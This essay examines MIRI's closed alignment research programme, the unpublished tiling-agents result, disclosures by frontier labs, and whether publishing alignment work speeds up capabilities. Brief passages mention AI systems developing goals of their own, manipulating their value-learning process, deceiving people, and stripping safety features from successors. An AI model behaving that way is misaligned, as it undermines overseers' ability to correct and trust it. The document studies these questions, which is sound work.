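### MIRI's hidden programme in outline

MIRI described its new research in the same post that announced the nondisclosure rule. Soares named three themes in the research and wrote that it came from separate ideas by himself, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had begun a precursor about three years earlier.

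MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong a neural network's output is, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network may be very capable, but nobody designed its inner workings and they are hard to interpret. MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and aim from the start. It wanted something that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, though it did not expect to match existing methods for speed or convenience. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed".

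MIRI also wanted to make parts of an AI system's thinking transparent without going back to the hand-written rules and symbols of early AI, which are easy to read but work poorly in messy real-world situations.

Finally, it was running software experiments on alignment problems that it considered deeper than any people had tried to study this way before. Soares didn't identify the problems. Elsewhere in the post, he told job applicants that the work might, for example, shed light on whether there is a "loophole-free" way to put an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. With such a limit, someone could run a powerful system and know that it was not searching harder for solutions than they intended.

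MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". The compiler rejects a program that uses a value of one type where another belongs. Type theory is the mathematics behind type systems like this one. In a dependent type system, a type can refer to particular values, so it can specify that a list has exactly five entries or that a sorting program sorts correctly. When MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prolific author of Haskell software, it linked his background in functional programming to the mix of theory and engineering in its new research (MIRI, 2018).

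A year later, MIRI (2019) told donors that a significant portion of its work was in Haskell and benefited from experience with dependent types. It also gave one hint about the mathematics. Soares said progress felt like noticing, for example, that order theory, which studies how some things can rank above others, was the right tool for three apparently different problems. He did not say what the problems were.

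These descriptions are detailed enough to help a programmer decide whether to apply for a job, but not to let anyone repeat an experiment. They also do not show how much MIRI produced, though its budget and staff give a rough idea. MIRI expected its research team to reach 20 people in February 2020, and it spent around $6 million in 2019 and slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. The 2017 programme was its largest focus in those years, so it probably left behind a lot of code and notes.

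MIRI (2020) described the goal slightly more clearly in its review of that year, when its leaders gave up on the programme. Soares wrote that he had been most excited about an attempt to find practical foundations, not based on gradient descent, for AI that people could align. He didn't know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. These explanations have quite different implications for whether another researcher should try again, but choosing between them requires knowing what MIRI had tried, which the review did not include.

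### What former staff have added

Kmett is the former MIRI researcher whose public accounts come closest to describing the Haskell work, but they mostly concern his own projects. He told Serokell's *Functional Futures*, a programming podcast, that at MIRI he had mainly worked on making functional programming scale. He was designing coda, a language with dependent types and Haskell's type classes, which let programmers write code that works for any type with certain properties. In languages such as Agda and Coq, programmers can prove that a program is correct but have to satisfy the type checker at almost every step. Kmett wanted people to be able to write quickly, as they do in Haskell, and add the proofs later.

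Coda was not obviously part of the secret programme. In a forum comment written about 16 months after joining MIRI, Kmett explained that he worked "around the edges" of its research, looking for obstacles he could remove. Some of the work he wanted to do did not seem feasible in private because he needed a lot of outside feedback. He sometimes helped "behind the curtain" when a MIRI project touched on something he knew about, but he did not describe those projects. His account supports MIRI's description of its tools but adds almost nothing about what MIRI built with them.

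Other staff have been no more specific. A MIRI researcher answering public questions in 2019 said his share of the closed work involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that some research should be highly secretive, but that his experience at MIRI had left him "somewhat burned-out" about doing such research. His account is credible evidence that secret work existed, but it doesn't describe what the work contained.

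An older case is even less well documented. A reviewer who assessed AI safety groups for donors in 2018 knew of at least one time, in 2010, when MIRI decided not to publish something for reasons similar to those behind its later rule. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI had never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten about it. If so, nobody would think to check whether the danger had passed, or to make the kind of explicit decision that MIRI's 2018 rule required before a result could be released.

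Soares has also said that he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities research if he put his mind to it. He said this was different from being confident that any would work, since most ideas don't. MIRI's safety argument was meant to protect ideas like these, which may amount to several important discoveries or to none.

### The tiling agents problem

The most definite result on the list is mathematical. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own program or build a successor, and its makers want to be sure that it won't remove its safety features in the process. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) explains that a set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that neither will choose a change that removes it. The name comes from a model in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, in which each agent approves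 the construction of another very like itself, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

The most straightforward way to build such an agent runs into a difficulty in logic. Let the agent reason in a formal theory $T$, such as a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, and let it act only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Write $S(b)$ for "action $b$ is safe" and $\Box S(b)$ for "$T$ proves that $b$ is safe". The agent knows that its successor will do $b$ only if $\Box S(b)$ holds. To conclude that the successor will behave safely, it needs to prove

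$$\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b)$$

for every action $b$ that the successor might take. This looks harmless, since it means only that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. But according to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, if $T$ can prove $\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b)$, then $T$ can already prove $S(b)$. The agent can therefore trust its successor about an action only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe. It would have to check all the successor's possible decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent can't.

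The agent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor, one that also assumes $T$ is reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved and called their extension to uncertain environments "very crude".

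In November 2018, Soares wrote that while focusing on the new research he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version" of the problem. In a footnote, he promised that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He knew the subject well, having written a walkthrough of the original paper about five years earlier. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts, includes the walkthrough.

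The promised paper does not appear to have come out. When Demski reviewed the state of tiling research in 2024, he described two other lines of work from MIRI. One used reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can predict the output of any program, including one that consults the oracle. These let an agent reason about agents like itself, but they require a kind of computation that doesn't seem possible in our universe. The other used logical induction and had produced a limited tiling result. Demski did not mention a solution by Soares, though he referred to "many unpublished results and ideas", including some of his own from the previous summer. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing the problem.

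People outside that group were still working through the basics in 2025. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe, shows how it fails to prove itself safe, and presents a small change that restores its trust in itself. Payor asked readers to point him to existing literature. If a 2018 paper had solved the original problem, it would have been an obvious one to suggest.

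The loss to the alignment record is hard to judge. The solution may contain a mistake, which might also explain why it was never published. Even if it is correct, it may matter less than it once did, because Demski has lost interest in the purely logical approach. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough for the purpose, and that their solutions look less suspicious. But anyone with the right training could check a proof, so this is one of the few withheld items whose value outsiders could determine fairly quickly.

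The result seems to have stayed private because nobody finished writing it up, and probably not because it was dangerous. Soares intended to publish, but he explained in the footnote that he was not putting much time into writing papers. Any organisation that makes exposition a low priority runs the same risk.

### What MIRI published in the same years

MIRI continued to publish throughout the closed years, mostly mathematics and conceptual writing. In practice, researchers could publish a project without much procedure if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public.

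Scott Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* appeared in late 2018, around the time of the announcement, and they expanded it considerably in 2020. It is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program is outside the board and can represent all of it, but a robot is smaller than its surroundings and has no sharp boundary with them. The robot also has to reason about itself, because its actions and faults affect what happens, and it may have parts that work against one another. Most standard theories of rational choice leave out these complications.

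Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* (2020) removed another common assumption, that there is a fixed agent with fixed inputs and outputs. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent could be, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a rule that gives the resulting state of the world for each pair:

$$A \times E \rightarrow W$$

The same situation can have many frames. Someone studying a company could treat the whole firm as the agent, or only the director, with the staff as part of the environment. Garrabrant used the mathematics to work out when one agent is part of another, and how to describe an agent that makes its choices in sequence.

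Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with a different gap. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and updates its confidence in them as evidence arrives. This can go badly wrong if none of the hypotheses is true, which is usually the case when the reasoner is much smaller than the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The reasoner then judges a plan by its worst expected result across the possibilities the hypothesis leaves open. MIRI was interested in infra-Bayesianism because it seemed to apply to so many of the institute's problems, from decision theory to how a reasoner can think about itself.

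Some of the public work concerned ordinary machine learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others, argued that a trained system may develop a goal of its own, which can differ from the one its training rewarded. Garrabrant considered the paper comparable in importance to *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties in alignment, and MIRI was "extremely happy" with the research other groups produced in response. Hubinger also wrote a paper comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and Stuart Armstrong worked with DeepMind researchers on how an agent can manipulate the process meant to teach it what to value.

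This is a respectable output for a group of about 20 people, but it poorly reflects how they spent their time. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Its largest effort was building software to test ideas about new foundations for AI, and it published hardly any of that work. Some of the public work also came from research associates based elsewhere, such as Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Someone who judged MIRI by its publications could have concluded that it had mainly continued its earlier mathematics, and would have missed the programme its leaders cared about most.

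### Facts that frontier labs disclosed later

In at least a few cases, outsiders can compare what a frontier lab knew with what later came out. Two of these cases involve Anthropic.

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce long passages of a document about Claude's character and values. A language model can easily invent a plausible document, so he generated the text repeatedly and looked for wording that stayed the same. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said that such extractions weren't always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful, and that Anthropic intended to publish the full version. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised version as a new constitution for Claude.

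The document was part of Anthropic's method for making a model behave well, so it belonged in the alignment record. Its eventual release suggests that Anthropic did not consider it very dangerous, and Askell said the company had still been revising it. But outsiders have only a reconstruction of the earlier text, so they can't be sure which differences from the published version are Anthropic's changes and which are the model's errors. Weiss's method also works only for text that a model has memorised, so it could not recover an internal experiment that never entered the training data.

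The other disclosure was about computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

Such an error also distorts outsiders' view of a lab's methods. Researchers often assume that a model's capability depends on its effective computing power, $E = C \times a$, where $C$ is the number of operations used in training and $a$ is the efficiency of the training methods. If outsiders judge $E$ correctly from a model's performance but believe that $C$ is three times its real value, they will think the methods are a third as efficient as they are. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so outsiders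 who relied on the high estimates would have underrated the main source of progress. An upper limit on $C$ that covers most models still does not let them calculate $a$ for any particular one.

OpenAI's belated perplexity figures are a similar case. In all these examples, the information came out because a user found it or the company had a reason to release it, so the examples are probably not typical of what remains hidden. A company has much less reason to volunteer the kind of poor test result that DeepMind's scientists said the company held back, and a user is unlikely to extract one from a model.

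### Attempts to measure the gap

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 that qualified by approach. They found few or no papers on three topics: creating misaligned models to study them, the safety of several AI systems interacting, and designing systems to be safe from the start. The figures are now more than two years old, and the labs have changed a great deal since.

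A company may have published few papers on a topic because it did little work on it or because it withheld the results. A company that completes 40 safety projects and publishes them all has the same paper count as one that completes 200 and publishes 40. Delaney and colleagues recognised that companies might withhold some safety research for good reasons, so they also considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each approach. This can help readers guess where unpublished work might be, but not how much of it there is.

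The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. In the 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

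Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and several companies. A company could also score well without publishing much alignment research, since the index covers facts about its products. For example, it would gain points for describing its training data even if it had withheld papers on how its models deceive people.

Neither measure can detect research that a publication policy discouraged from the start. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not rigour or merit, and that this affected which projects people would take on, since they saw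 little point in work they didn't expect to be cleared. The account comes from one anonymous person, but the incentive it describes would exist wherever researchers want to publish and reviewers often refuse. MIRI had hoped its policy would have the opposite effect, because its researchers knew from the start that they would probably not publish, so a refusal would have mattered less to them.

A lab could provide better information without releasing anything dangerous. Each year it could report how many safety projects its staff began and finished, how many papers they asked to publish, and how many its reviewers refused for commercial, security or safety reasons. An outside auditor would need to check a sample, because the lab could otherwise label a commercial refusal as a safety one. These figures would supply the total that Delaney and colleagues lacked.

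The tiling proof would probably be the easiest thing for MIRI to release first. MIRI could also release the code and notes from the programme it abandoned, or let a few trusted mathematicians read them if it still considers them risky. In 2018, it could have prepared for a later release of the proof by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the document that reveals nothing useful about its contents and would be different if a single character changed. If MIRI later released the proof, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that MIRI had written it by 2018.

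Projects that nobody began would leave no document to release or hash. To learn about them, someone would have to ask researchers what they had wanted to work on, and their employers would have to let them answer.

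## Did closed research go faster or better?

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares predicted that secrecy would speed up the institute's research. Two years later he wrote that its main research programme had largely failed. The work might have gone even more slowly in the open, so this doesn't refute his prediction. But MIRI reported on its progress along the way, and several former staff have described working under the secrecy.

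### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In a December 2019 update to donors, a year after MIRI announced the policy, Soares wrote that the new research had progressed more slowly than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress", by which he meant that he felt less confused each week (MIRI 2019). He and his colleagues would get stuck on something for hours, then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own thinking, and had expected exciting results sooner. He still expected some "reasonably soon", and noted that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

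Tracking confusion makes sense when the aim is deconfusion, but it is a poor way to measure speed because someone can become steadily less confused about a plan that won't work. If the research had been open, other people could have compared Soares's impression with the theorems and programs his team had produced.

In December 2020, MIRI said its leaders had lost hope in the programme, partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue the work. Others moved to different experiments, and some left because MIRI was turning away from research that suited them.

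This verdict covered only the programme that began in 2017. MIRI ran many smaller research efforts alongside it, and most of that work was also closed. The 2020 report praised some of the published work and gave no verdict on the rest, so some of MIRI's closed research may have gone well.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described the next two years as a search for better plans, with smaller-scale support for agent foundations and for what remained of the 2017 programme. It then put policy and communications ahead of research, partly because the programme had failed. In addition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run and that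 more of this research should be experimental.

Late in 2024, MIRI concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at the institute and in the wider field, much of which published its work. By MIRI's standard, open research was also too slow, so this judgment doesn't show whether closed research was faster.

### Staff and spending

MIRI added people to the programme over time. The institute's research staff grew from about 11 at the end of 2017 to 19 two years later. It spent about $6 million in 2019, more than the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had forecast. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

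MIRI did not publish its spending on closed work separately. Most of its budget went to salaries, but the budget also covered public research, recruitment workshops and, in 2020, moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Its total spending of $13.7 million in 2019 and 2020 is therefore an upper limit for the closed work in those years, and the true figure could be much lower. In 2025 a reader suggested that MIRI could at least publish the hours spent on projects too dangerous to describe. The employee who replied did not give a number.

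The growth also makes the pace of the work harder to interpret. A team that nearly doubles in two years spends a lot of time teaching newcomers, who can't read up on a closed programme before they arrive.

### Three possible causes

The three causes that Soares could not choose between would probably have left different traces in MIRI's notes and code, and secrecy could have contributed more to some of those causes than to others.

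| Possible cause | What the notes and code would probably contain | How secrecy could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor execution | Experiments that the team never finished, or that bugs spoiled | Fewer people could spot mistakes or suggest better tools |
| A very difficult domain | Several competent attempts that got stuck in the same place | Not much, unless someone in another field knew a way round |
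| Flawed theory | Experiments that worked properly but contradicted the theory | Outside critics could not point out the flaw |

If secrecy harmed the programme, it probably did so by making the execution worse or by letting a flaw in the theory survive too long. Kantrowitz's argument about hidden errors applies most directly to flaws in the theory.

Outsiders can't tell which cause was responsible without the notes and code. Soares had all of it and couldn't tell either, so releasing the material might not settle the question. But outside readers might judge it more impartially, since they wouldn't have spent three years hoping the research would work.

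In 2025 a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion while answering questions about the institute's fundraiser, described an ambitious past research project involving many people and a speculative idea. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet", although it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the project to 2020 and 2021, whereas MIRI dates its main programme to 2017–2020 and describes 2021 as a year of smaller efforts. The employee may have misremembered the dates or meant a later project, but the description fits the 2017 programme better than anything else MIRI has made public.

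The employee concluded from MIRI's successes and failures that a project needs an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones. The employee did not blame secrecy. The employee also called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

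That team published a great deal, so this is close to a comparison of open and closed work inside one organisation, and the open work did far better. But ideas can become basic to other people's discussions only if those people can read them, so closed research can't succeed by this measure, however good it is. The agent foundations work was also older and needed fewer people, which the employee said improved its chances.

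### What researchers could ask each other

Some of MIRI's research was secret well before the 2018 announcement. Jessica Taylor worked there from 2015 until June 2017 and contributed to logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that the institute became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She also recalled that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them.

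According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to admit that it was secret. Instead, they were to discuss their projects with an executive, who would put people doing similar work in touch.

Under this arrangement, two researchers would find out that their problems were related only if the executive noticed first. This is a serious drawback for theoretical work. If three people had each been working on one of the problems Soares connected through order theory, and hadn't discussed their work, they could easily have missed the connection.

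Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. In a later reply, he said that various researchers had wanted to do closed work, and that the staff had long discussions about whether a project's leader could keep private such things as the direction of the research or the names of the people doing it. He recalled telling them something like "come to me if you're having trouble", in an effort to get everyone back to research. Taylor remembered leadership imposing a rule at a meeting. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

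They disagree about whether researchers had to go through Soares or merely could. Even his version gives some reason to doubt that secrecy frees people to think, since he says researchers kept returning to questions about privacy when he wanted them to be doing research. The 2018 policy may have helped, because there is less to argue about when nearly everything is closed by default.

Readers of Taylor's post disagreed about whether such rules were excessive. One pointed out that military contractors work under much stricter ones, and that it is normal for them to ask a senior person what they may discuss. Another replied that people who understand the danger of AI should be able to talk to each other without permission, since they need to be as productive as possible. Taylor argued more narrowly that the rule concealed only who was working on something secret, and that a rival could learn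 hardly anything about AI from that. She would have let people say that they were on a secret project without saying which one, as Conjecture's policy did in 2022.

In a second post, under the username jessicata, Taylor wrote that MIRI had seemed to put secrecy above making progress at a decent pace. She complained that researchers couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was also secret. In the comments she said she didn't believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, and noted that it had put out far fewer good publications since 2017. But a group that stops publishing most of its results will have fewer good publications even if its research improves. Taylor had also left before most of the closed work was done, and she acknowledged that disillusionment might have affected her judgement. Soares thought many of the claims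 in the post were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

### A small team in 2022 and 2023

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), a discussion between Kwa and other members of his team, provides more detailed evidence from a later and much smaller project. Kwa joined in September 2022 and stayed for a year, working part time for the second half. The team grew from three researchers to six. They first studied how an AI system's abilities might carry over to new situations even if its alignment did not, and then how an idealised goal-directed mind would think. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

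Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team produced. They would take up a problem, decide that it was intractable or not really what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he considered those ideas close to capabilities insights. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

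Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the purpose of the project was to learn to think as he did, it was hard to tell which ideas were whose. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have had to work out which of his ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said that he had meant them to answer to Vivek Hebbar, one of the original three, on privacy, and that this might not have been clear to everyone. If so, their uncertainty made the rules stricter in practice than he intended.

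Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. One was that other computer scientists had already tried similar approaches, so few easy discoveries were left. This is the best example in these accounts of a closed project losing time for lack of outside criticism. But the criticism came from just one well-chosen outsider, whom the team could have consulted in confidence at the start without publishing anything.

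A member of the team later explained why they had been so careful. They worried about a case in which they had little chance of a big success, while sharing their ideas carried a 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities research whether they succeeded or not. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $V$ the value of a success and $H$ the harm from helping capabilities. If the project does good only by succeeding, then working openly does more good than harm when

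$$pV > 0.15H$$

A success has to be worth at least 1.5 times the harm if the chance of success is 10%, and at least 15 times if the chance is 1%. The same team member admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in work like this, so the calculation could justify either policy.

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious". He thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so they could have worked in public until they began to get impressive results and then closed the project. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy requirements basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

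The members gave other reasons for the failure. Apart from Peter Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, none of the original researchers had more than a year and a half of research experience. Gillen estimated that trouble communicating with Soares had slowed the project by a factor of about two. Barnett thought they had often lost months on directions that Soares did not consider promising. Secrecy may have made this worse, since an adviser's views are harder to predict when he can't explain his reasons. But the team mostly attributed the trouble to differences in how they and Soares thought and talked, which would have been a problem in an open project too.

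Gillen also described part of the team's work, in which he tried to model an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Each time he fixed one fault in the model he found another, until he needed the agent to reason about its own future planning. This was one of the problems that motivated logical induction, and he came away with more respect for that work. He could compare his attempt with logical induction because MIRI had published it, whereas the next person to try something like the 2017 programme will have nothing to compare it with.

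Kwa's project was not part of that programme, but another participant in the discussion had heard a complaint from past MIRI employees that may be about the programme. They said managers had asked them to build one component without telling them what it was for, which made it hard to know which design trade-offs to make. Kwa had heard similar complaints, though nobody had given his own team components to build. This evidence is second-hand and undated. If it describes the 2017 programme, secrecy among colleagues would be one reason MIRI carried out the work badly.

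### One programme and no comparison group

A failure is weak evidence about secrecy when the programme was likely to fail anyway. Suppose that an ambitious programme has a 10% chance of success in the open, and that secrecy either doubles this to 20% or halves it to 5%. The programme will then fail 80% of the time if secrecy helps and 95% of the time if it hurts. Someone who started out thinking that the two effects were equally likely should, after seeing a failure, put the probability that secrecy hurts at

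$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

This is barely better than a coin toss. A success would have been more informative, but it would still have raised the probability that secrecy helps to only 80%. These numbers are invented, but any long shot will probably fail whether or not secrecy helps, so a failure is weak evidence either way.

Soares's 2019 forecast is slightly more informative. He had worked under the policy for a year and knew the research well, but he still expected exciting results too early. This is only weak evidence against a large speed-up, because researchers are often too optimistic about when they will finish, and he might have been just as wrong about an open programme.

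One could compare MIRI's closed years with the open ones before them, because Soares described the new research as "quite contiguous" with the institute's earlier mathematics. The open years produced logical induction, and the closed programme has produced no similar public result. However, the closed programme involved far more engineering and a larger team, and if big results come years apart, three or four years without one may just be bad luck.

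One could also compare open and closed projects that MIRI ran at the same time under the same managers, but the comparison could be biased because the researchers decided which projects to open. If they published the modest, obviously safe ones and kept the ambitious ones closed, the closed projects would fail more often even if secrecy did no harm.

Comparisons with other organisations have a similar weakness. Kwa had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group in Berkeley, had used a method much like Soares's. They started from two intuitions that seemed to conflict. Theorems imply that nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour alone, yet people do it fairly well every day. CHAI's researchers got past this stage quickly and went on to theory and experiments, which Kwa's team never did. He guessed that CHAI had chosen an easier problem,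 and he didn't think its line of research had led anywhere.

MIRI's report on 2020 is some evidence that researchers had liked the closed retreats for the uninterrupted time together rather than the secrecy. During the pandemic, many researchers moved to fairly rural areas and lived and worked in small groups. They felt that research and coordination went faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most. MIRI added that small retreats had long seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, which it attributed partly to their novelty and short duration, without mentioning secrecy.

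MIRI was unusual in expecting secrecy to speed up its research. Conjecture conceded in its policy that secrecy "can hurt productivity" but adopted it for safety.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

MIRI could learn more about what slowed its 2017 programme by giving a few trusted researchers the team's notes in the order they were written, and asking after each batch what they would do next and what looked wrong. The readers should not know how the work turned out, and some of the batches should come from open projects of about the same age. If most readers quickly noticed a flaw that MIRI took two years to find, then the lack of outside criticism probably delayed the programme a lot. If they saw nothing wrong and got stuck where the team did, the difficulty of the research would better explain the slow progress.

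Former staff could supply other evidence without describing the research. They could estimate how many hours a month they spent deciding what they were allowed to say, how often they discovered that a colleague had already solved their problem, and how much time they had spent writing for outsiders before the policy. MIRI expected to save that writing time, and the saving might be larger than everything it lost.

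A proper test would have to compare many projects. An organisation could choose at random which projects to keep closed for their first year, set milestones in advance, and have the same outside judges assess them all confidentially. Twenty projects would be too few. If six out of ten closed projects and three out of ten open ones reached their milestones, a gap at least that large in favour of secrecy would still arise nearly one time in five even if secrecy had no effect. MIRI, with 20 researchers, could not have run such a test alone, but several organisations could pool their results.

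Nobody would agree to publish a dangerous project because of a lottery, so the test would have to use projects that everyone considered safe. It could still test most of Soares's prediction, since he expected researchers to benefit from having no audience and no papers to write, and those benefits should also appear on safe projects. The test would miss any benefit from no longer having to worry about danger.

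## Does publishing alignment research speed up AI capabilities?

Withholding alignment research makes people safer only if publishing it would have helped someone build dangerous AI sooner. Publishing it may also help others prevent the danger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses what makes one effect larger than the other. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it soon after the dispute over GPT-2 and were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, so they called the two sides attackers and defenders.

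### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A paper does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers, or for those who can't understand it or can't afford to turn it into a working system. Who falls into the zone depends on what researchers release. Code mainly helps weaker groups, because stronger ones can rebuild it from the paper. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable groups.

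Defenders gain under similar conditions, but they also need a defence that works and is cheap enough to spread. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock case. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which people can't change quickly.

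"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that increased misuse could still be worth publishing. In an early 2020 newsletter, MIRI quoted its warning about borrowing rules from computer security.

With alignment research, people worry more about careless developers than about criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their framework could also cover carelessness if negligent users took the place of attackers. The best defence may then be to fix the technology itself, and researchers could delay a paper until someone has done so. An alignment paper may help well-funded developers slightly behind the leaders most, because the leading labs could probably discover many results themselves and a student could not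 afford to apply them. This would narrow the lead that Bostrom wanted careful developers to keep.

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups have the same result and each expects the others to release it, all ten may release it even though they would all have preferred that none did. This is good advice for a field that can coordinate, but MIRI and Conjecture could bind only themselves, so the benefit of their secrecy depended on what others were about to find.

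### Learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step towards harder alignment methods, which researchers could not test until the simple version worked. OpenAI's initial project on language models finished in 2019. Early in 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with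 human feedback. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer app.

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guessed that everything he did at OpenAI up to 2020, including early work on training language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for only a small part of its progress.

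Christiano estimated that the whole release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while a critic in the discussion estimated eight to sixteen. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment, in a year when total AI investment might be $200 billion to $500 billion. The critic expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI. Christiano replied that an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two.

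All these figures are guesses, and they depend on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano attributed most of it to the free, convenient chat interface and to the fact that the public had missed earlier progress. He had seen comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated answers was only modestly worse than one trained with RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it economically unviable. Outsiders suspected that Microsoft had not used RLHF. But another participant thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot poorly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much.

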